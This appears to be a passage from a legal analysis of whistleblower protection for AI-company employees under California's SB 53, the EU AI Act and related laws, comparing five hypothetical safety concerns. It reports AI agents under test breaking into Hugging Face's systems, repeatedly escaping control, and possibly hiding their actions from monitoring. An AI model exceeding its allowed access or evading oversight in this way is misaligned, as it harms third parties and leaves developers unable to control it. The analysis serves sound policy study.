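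Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to update the employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. Employees may use this channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. The Institute for Law & AI notes that if a company identified and dismissed an honest employee with weak evidence, the employee could have used the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify employees who report anonymously.

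In a lawsuit under SB 53, the burden of proof is about as favourable to the employee as under the aviation and nuclear statutes. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation before the case ends, if it has reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The court must consider whether the retaliation might discourage other employees from speaking, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This could matter a great deal to an employee who might otherwise wait years for a remedy, as Walter Tamosaitis and John Barnett did.

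Lawyers disagree about what an employee who wins can recover. SB 53 mentions lawyers' fees and court orders but not back pay or damages, and Luskin predicted further litigation over this. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig assumes employees can recover damages. That seems the better reading, because SB 53 adds to other remedies under state law instead of replacing them. An employee could also bring a public-policy claim, as Richard Green did. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which the Institute for Law & AI considers too little to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

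SB 53 also deals with the doubt about whether section 1102.5 covers confidentiality agreements that employees sign individually. The new section expressly forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, including reports under section 1102.5. But it does not mention agreements under which former employees lose their shares if they criticise the company. A court might treat the loss of shares as retaliation, though it would first have to decide whether a former employee still counts as a covered employee.

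### The five concerns under SB 53

The table assumes that the employer is a large frontier developer and that the employee reports to the right person.

| Concern | Breach of SB 53 (any employee can report) | Catastrophic danger (only covered employees can report) |
|---|---|---|
| A. The company skipped a promised biological-risk test | Yes | Only if other evidence suggests the model is dangerous |
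| B. An unreleased model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, with no promise broken | No | Probably |
| C. AI agents under test entered another organisation's computers | Only if the company broke its framework, misdescribed its controls or had to report the incident | Arguable: a later escape would have to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property |
| D. The company secures its weights poorly | Only if it is breaking its framework or has misdescribed its security | Arguable: the employee must connect a theft to one of the listed disasters |
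| E. A chatbot harms many vulnerable users | Probably not | No, because the harm comes from many separate incidents |

SB 53 improves coverage most for concern A. Before SB 53, the employee would have had to argue that the broken promise misled customers or investors. Now the employee can compare the framework with the testing records. If the company claims in its transparency report that it ran the test, the employee can also report a false statement.

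For concern B, protection depends on the employee's job. A safety tester who sees the results is probably a covered employee. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons and covers risks from development and storage, so the model does not have to be released first. An engineer who builds billing software and sees the same results on a shared screen probably has no protection under SB 53.

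We can roughly estimate the effect using the first section's invented industry with few rules, where a legality-based law protected 9 of 100 serious reports. If detailed frameworks cover 20 more concerns and bind the employer directly, and the other percentages stay the same, the law protects another 12 reports. Suppose also that 10 of the remaining 60 concerns are potential catastrophes, that 80 percent of the people who report them have good grounds, and that half of those people are covered employees who go to the right recipient. That adds 4 more reports, for a total of 25. If the frameworks are vague and cover only 5 more concerns, the total is 16.

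### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

A case of Concern C arose within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and according to KQED, the law did not require OpenAI to report it. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and a spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

KQED's explanation is that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This seems too broad, because the exclusion applies only when a model deceives its developer during a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. The better explanation is that nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold.

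If records showed that the models had hidden their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, an OpenAI employee might still have been able to argue that the models had deceived the developer and that this showed a greater catastrophic risk. If that argument was right, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the incident. The employee could also have checked whether OpenAI had broken a commitment in its framework, which must explain how the company manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

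In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Under the monitoring rule, an employee could report unmonitored tests as a violation before any model escaped.

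Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said these requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find the costs harder to bear (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. California could limit the burden by applying the new duties only to large developers, as SB 53 already does with its framework requirement. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

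### Is the danger clause too narrow?

The early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Lawmakers narrowed this coverage in the first week of September 2025, shortly before passing the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the change as a balance. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that AI companies were worried about their trade secrets.

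SB 53 protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, not to the press, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law. This weakens the argument about trade secrets. A better argument for the limit is that safety staff are more likely to understand what they see. But outside testers may understand a model just as well, and SB 53 doesn't protect them unless a court decides that they are employees.

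Under SB 53, an employee can report a skipped test before anyone is hurt, and a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before it materialises. The Public Press also wrote that the law protects employees only after someone has been hurt or if they predict a catastrophe, but this treats the list of critical safety incidents as a list of what employees can report. The list determines who is a covered employee and what the company must report. When the newspaper asked Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, whether the law protected reports made before the harm, he answered, "I think it would be before or after," which is correct based on the text of the law.

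Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the newspaper that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. The reasonable-cause test weakens this objection, since employees don't have to prove how many people would die. But they still need some basis for thinking the number could exceed 50. The Institute for Law & AI calls this threshold unprecedented and worries that uncertainty about whether a risk meets it will keep people silent. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover serious harm to a single person.

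Wiener has said that SB 53 is the first law he knows of to protect reports of unsafe practices that may be legal. The Public Press replied that laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railroads already did this. That is true of the rail statute, but AIR21, the aviation statute, requires a report to concern a violation. AIR21 therefore gives an engineer who thinks a legal aircraft design could kill hundreds of people less protection than SB 53 gives a safety tester with a similar fear about an AI model.

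A protected report may also prompt no action. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General's office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These hires would help the office understand a report about a pathogen, but it would still need a legal ground to act.

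### California sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta used laws other than SB 53 when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the Unfair Competition Law as a ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices.

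Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, and that it missed or ignored signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack. He also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has decided whether the allegations are true or whether these laws apply.

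Two of the allegations, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that it misled the public about its safeguards, closely resemble breaches of SB 53. If those policies were part of its published framework, an employee could have reported the failure to follow them as a violation. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), while the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. But a court could count many violations, and Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its tests.

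Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit may already help whistleblowers. An employee who reports badly contained tests under section 1102.5 can now point out that the attorney general also believes such tests are illegal. If a court later rejects his theory, employees will find it harder to defend their belief that the tests break the law. Starting in January 2027, his office must also publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, which should give the first indication of how many people use SB 53.

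### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, makes breaches of similar duties reportable in that state, including the duty to follow a published framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, so an employee can report a missed deadline much sooner.

RAISE has no danger clause, but New York employees have less need for one than Californians do, because the state's general whistleblower law already covers reports of danger. An engineer in a company's New York office could report concern B without being on the safety team or estimating whether more than 50 people could be hurt. The same law might cover concern E. RAISE helps most with concern A, where an employee may be able to prove a broken promise but not a danger.

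Illinois also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, and The Next Web describes the Illinois and New York requirements as stronger than California's. Illinois's general whistleblower law, like New York's, already covers reports of danger, so the new duties in SB 315 mainly help employees who can show that a company broke a rule but cannot show how dangerous the violation was.

California law might even protect a Californian employee who reports a breach of these laws, because section 1102.5 covers violations of a "state or federal statute" without specifying which state. An employer would probably argue that the legislature meant California.

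### Could federal law override SB 53?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the US Attorney General to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The order does not itself repeal SB 53. A court would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or Congress would have to override it.

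SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow a designated federal standard on incident reporting instead of the state's, if the federal one is at least as strict. A company that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53, so its employees would still have a violation to report under section 1102.5.

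A broader federal law could remove more protection. If Congress overrode state safety duties without replacing them, employees could no longer cite a company's failure to follow its safety framework as a violation of California law. The danger clause might still apply if Congress overrode only rules on AI development and left employment law alone. But employees could not count on the clause, because in *Ventress*, federal aviation rules blocked a whistleblower's claims under California employment law.

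The Next Web reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the Guardian he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and expected one in early 2027. Such standards could give employees in every state a violation to report, but most of them would still need a whistleblower law that covered them, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has not passed. If Congress preempted SB 53 without setting standards of its own, a Californian who discovered a skipped biological-risk test would again have to argue that the company had misled its customers or investors.

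## How far does the EU AI Act close the gap?

Employees can cite a broader company duty under the EU AI Act than under California's SB 53. Companies that offer the most powerful AI models in the EU must assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose, regardless of what the companies promise in their own safety frameworks. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected an employee in Paris who reports a breach of this duty, but it does not protect an employee in San Francisco who is fired for sending the same report to the same regulator.

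### How a 2019 directive came to cover AI

The protection comes from an older law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum standards that every EU country must write into its own law. Like South Korea's whistleblower law, it depends on a list, covering breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, nuclear safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security.

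The AI Act did not exist when the EU drew up that list. Article 87 of the Act fills the gap by applying the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*).

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 87 took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026. During that year, AI companies had new duties, but an employee who reported a breach had no clear protection. This supports the rival explanation from the first section, because the new rules did little for employees until a whistleblower law covered them.

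Some reports about AI were protected earlier because they also concerned a listed field. For example, an employee could report a chatbot that leaked personal data as a breach of privacy law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support group for AI insiders, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the whole AI Act was a product-safety law, so the Directive already covered it. That argument was uncertain, since the Directive identifies many of the product laws it covers by reference to lists in a 2019 regulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, warned that protection would not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act before August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

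### What counts as a breach

The Directive is legality-based, but it defines a breach more broadly than section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, because it includes conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of a rule. For example, if a company must test a model for biological risks and picks only questions it knows the model cannot answer, an employee could report that the test defeats the purpose of the requirement, even though the company ran one.

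The Directive also covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur", so an employee can report a planned release while the company can still stop it.

To be protected, the employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks the AI Act applies to a model does not lose protection because of that mistake. This matters in a new field, where even lawyers may disagree about what the law covers.

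### Who can report, and to whom

The Directive protects people who learn about a breach through their work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation over the report. The breach can be at another organisation that the person deals with through work. An outside tester who finds a problem at an AI company would therefore usually qualify, whereas SB 53 leaves most outside testers unprotected.

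A company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Employees can go straight to a public authority without using this channel first. People who report to EU bodies receive the same protection as those who report to national authorities.

Unlike SB 53 and section 1102.5, the Directive also protects some people who go to the press. At least one of these conditions must apply:

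- The person has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within three months (or six in justified cases).
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

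Under the Directive, James Hitesman, the New Jersey nurse who went to a television station, would probably have had to wait for the health officials' deadline to pass or show that the outbreak was an imminent danger.

The Directive's burden of proof is better for employees than that of the American statutes for aviation and nuclear power. An employee only has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had justified grounds. The Directive's examples of retaliation include "psychiatric or medical referrals", so Delta would have had to justify from the start of the case its decision to send Karlene Petitt for a mental health evaluation.

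Employees can disclose trade secrets or break a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe they must do so to reveal a breach. No contract can waive these rights. But these provisions may not help an employee who reveals a danger that involves no breach. Californians face the same problem with federal trade-secret law.

### A broad duty to reduce risk

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models of any size, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties are mostly about transparency, but they could still help an employee who knows that the documentation misdescribes a safety test.

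Article 55 matters more for safety. It applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and the company's revenue makes no difference. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
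3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
4. give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty works like the duty of reasonable care in California's vetoed SB 1047. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

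A company cannot escape this duty by promising less in its safety framework. The hypothetical Company Y promised very little in its framework, but its employees in the EU could still argue that its biological-risk tests fell short of the state of the art.

They would still face the usual problems with an open-ended standard. The Act does not say how far a company must reduce a risk, and few if any court decisions clarify this. An employee who considers the safeguards too weak is in the same position as the inspector who found small cracks in the pressure vessel.

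### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a more detailed way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter brings the broad duty closer to a management-based rule. A company that signs must write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and report the model's risks to the AI Office when it releases the model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. An employee can compare the company's conduct with these commitments, much as the nuclear inspector compared a weld with a drawing.

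Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself an infringement of the AI Act. Article 55 lets companies rely on the Code to show that they comply, but they can also try to show it another way. An employee who reports that the company skipped an outside evaluation should therefore explain why this also breaches Article 55, for example because the remaining tests were not state of the art.

In practice, this extra step may not be very difficult. If a company tells the regulator that it meets Article 55 by following the Code, an employee who knows it is not following the Code has good reason to suspect a breach of Article 55. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

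The argument is weaker for any part of the Code that goes beyond the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta would not sign partly because some measures went far beyond the Act. If he is right about a particular measure, an employee who reports that a company ignored it may not be reporting an infringement. The employee could still rely on having had reasonable grounds to believe it was one.

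The Code also lists, among the signs of a healthy safety culture, not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks from the company's models. This resembles danger-based protection because the wording does not mention a violation. But it is only an example in a voluntary code, so a dismissed employee probably could not win a lawsuit by citing it alone.

### The five concerns under the AI Act

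The table assumes that the company provides a model with systemic risk in the EU and that EU law governs the employee's contract.

| Concern | Breach of the AI Act | What the company could answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. The company skipped a promised biological-risk test before release | Probably | Its other tests were state of the art |
| B. An unreleased model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, with no promise broken | Arguable, if the company plans to release it in the EU with weak safeguards | The model is still in development, or the safeguards are good enough |
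| C. AI agents under test entered another organisation's computers | Arguable: the company may have controlled a risk poorly or failed to report a serious incident | The model was not yet on the market, or the harm was not serious |
| D. The company secures its weights poorly | Yes, if the security is inadequate | Its security is adequate against likely attackers |
| E. A chatbot harms many vulnerable users one at a time | Arguable: it may exploit vulnerable people or pose a systemic risk | The chatbot did not cause the harm |

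The Act improves most on American law for concern D. In their guide to the Directive, Koivula and Koch, who work at the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, use inadequate cybersecurity as their example of a breach that an employee could safely report. The employee does not have to wait until someone steals the weights, or show that a theft could lead to a catastrophe, which the danger clause in SB 53 does require.

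For concern C, the Code helps an employee show what the company should have reported. It gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and it mentions cyberattacks as an example. If that duty applied to the models under test, an OpenAI employee in the EU would have had a better argument than one in California that the company had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

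Concern E is the one that SB 53 misses almost completely. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they distort the person's behaviour in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the company does not intend this effect. A chatbot that draws lonely teenagers into self-harm could well be banned. An adult in a mental health crisis is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the crisis counts as a disability. The employee could also call the pattern a systemic risk, since the Code treats harmful manipulation as one.

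### Before release and inside the company

The Act helps much less with models that a company has not released. Article 2(8), in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory. If a company's agents escaped from an isolated test, the company would argue that it had not planned such a trial.

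This exclusion seems to conflict with Article 55, which requires providers to address risks from a model's development. One possible reading that reconciles them is that the duty begins only when the provider releases the model, but the provider must then be able to show that it addressed risks from earlier stages. The Code is stricter because it calls for providers to assess risks throughout a model's life.

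The employee with concern B can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting the planned release instead of the research. If managers intend to launch the model in the EU next month without good safeguards, a breach of Article 55 is arguably "very likely to occur". The argument fails if the company has no plans to release the model, or has not decided on its safeguards.

Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether employees can report risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but create no duties, suggests an answer. It excludes a company's own model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. On this reading, the Act would not cover a model that only sorts office email, but it might cover one that writes most of the code for the company's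 next chatbot, because the chatbot could depend on it.

SB 53 deals with internal use more clearly, because both its framework duty and its danger clause cover it.

### Employees outside the EU

The AI Act binds providers that offer models in the EU "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (Article 2(1)(a), as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American company can therefore breach Article 55 through decisions its staff make in California.

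But the staff who see those decisions may have no protection. According to Koivula and Koch, people are protected only if EU law governs their professional relationship, whatever their citizenship. This covers someone who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract, but not an ordinary employee in San Francisco. AIWI confirms that a Californian could use the EU's reporting channel without gaining the EU's protection against retaliation.

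California law does not fill this gap, because section 1102.5 covers only reports of violations of American law. An employee who alleges a breach of EU rules, as Devin Kim did, could look for an American violation in the same facts, such as a false statement that breaches SB 53. According to AIWI, some Americans might also be protected through the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company materially misled its shareholders.

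This could limit the Act's effect more than any weakness in Article 55. Take the industry with few rules from the first section, where 9 of 100 serious reports had protection. Suppose Article 55 covers 60 of the 100 concerns and binds the employer directly, 60 percent of the people reporting those concerns have reasonable grounds, and the law covers both the reporter and the chosen recipient in 90 percent of those cases. About 32 reports would qualify, more than the 25 in the more optimistic estimate for SB 53. If only a third of those reporters worked under EU contracts, the number would fall to about 11.

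### One directive, 27 national laws

Even inside the EU, protection depends on where someone works. A directive sets out what laws governments must pass, so a dismissed employee normally sues a private company under national law. According to Koivula and Koch, every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. But they also cite a 2024 Commission report that found several countries needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their measures against retaliation.

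Some countries may also be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. An employee there could argue that Article 87 applies anyway because it is part of a regulation, and regulations take effect without national legislation. The employer could answer that Article 87 merely refers to the Directive, which places its duties on governments. The employee's position would be uncertain until a court decided.

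Other countries go further than the Directive requires, which it permits. Ireland protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, in almost the same words as the British danger clause. France's law covers threats to the general interest. An employee in Dublin or Paris could therefore report concern B without arguing whether the AI Act applies to an unreleased model. Several American AI companies have offices in Dublin, so the Irish protection may matter in practice. But when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet chosen an official to receive reports about AI.

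### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to an AI provider can submit documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days, according to eucrim, and says within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no figures on how many people have used it.

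AIWI welcomed the tool as the first of its kind in the world, although it had advised on the tool's policies and so was not a neutral judge. One respondent to its survey of people at frontier AI companies said they wanted a channel where they could be certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". AIWI also stressed that the Office had not yet shown it could enforce the Act.

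The tool could mislead some users about their protection. It invites reports of violations and of other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee could therefore report a danger that breaches no rule and have no claim under the Directive if the company identified and dismissed them. Anonymity helps only as long as the company cannot work out who had access to the information.

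Insiders matter more because ordinary users cannot easily report these breaches. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the Office's separate complaints tool does not cover duties under Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own complaints channel, but they may never see the internal test results that reveal a breach.

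A report can now lead to enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and he thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

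The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered models' safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer, so an employee who knows the company described its tests falsely has another violation to report.

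The Office may struggle to follow up many complex reports because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### The Omnibus delay

The EU also postponed many of the Act's other duties, which delays the date from which employees can report breaches of them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment and credit-scoring software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect the duties for general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so it changes little for the five concerns.

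It matters more to someone who finds that recruitment software lacks proper human oversight. Before December 2027, this does not breach the high-risk rules. The employee could look for a breach of privacy law, which the Directive lists, but the Directive does not list EU discrimination law.

The employee may not even be able to report a future breach. Legal 500 explains that the rules will generally cover a system already on the market before the new date only if the company significantly changes its design afterwards. A company that sells its software before that date and makes no such change may never owe these duties, unless public authorities are meant to use the system.

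Industry had asked for a longer and wider pause. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year delay that would also cover general-purpose models, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules made it harder for European companies to compete. Raposo (2026), an academic critic of the Act, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the Omnibus merely "bought (itself) more time".

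These complaints are about the cost of complying, and they may be justified. But under a legality-based law, each duty that the EU delays or removes also reduces what employees can report with protection. If the EU protected reports of serious danger separately, as Ireland does, it could simplify the rules without weakening whistleblower protection as much.

### Compared with California

The EU protects more kinds of people than SB 53 does, especially compared with SB 53's danger clause, which covers only certain safety staff. In the EU, a contractor, a job applicant or an engineer who builds billing software is protected when reporting a breach of Article 55, and in some cases when taking it to the press.

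California's danger clause is narrower than the EU's duty, but it does not depend on a breach. If a released model has weak biological safeguards, the EU's broad duty usually protects employees better, because they do not have to show that more than 50 people could be hurt in a single incident. If the company keeps the model in its own laboratory, a Californian safety tester may be better off. The tester can report the danger under SB 53, while a colleague in a country that has adopted only the Directive's minimum would first have to show reasonable grounds for thinking that the AI Act applied.
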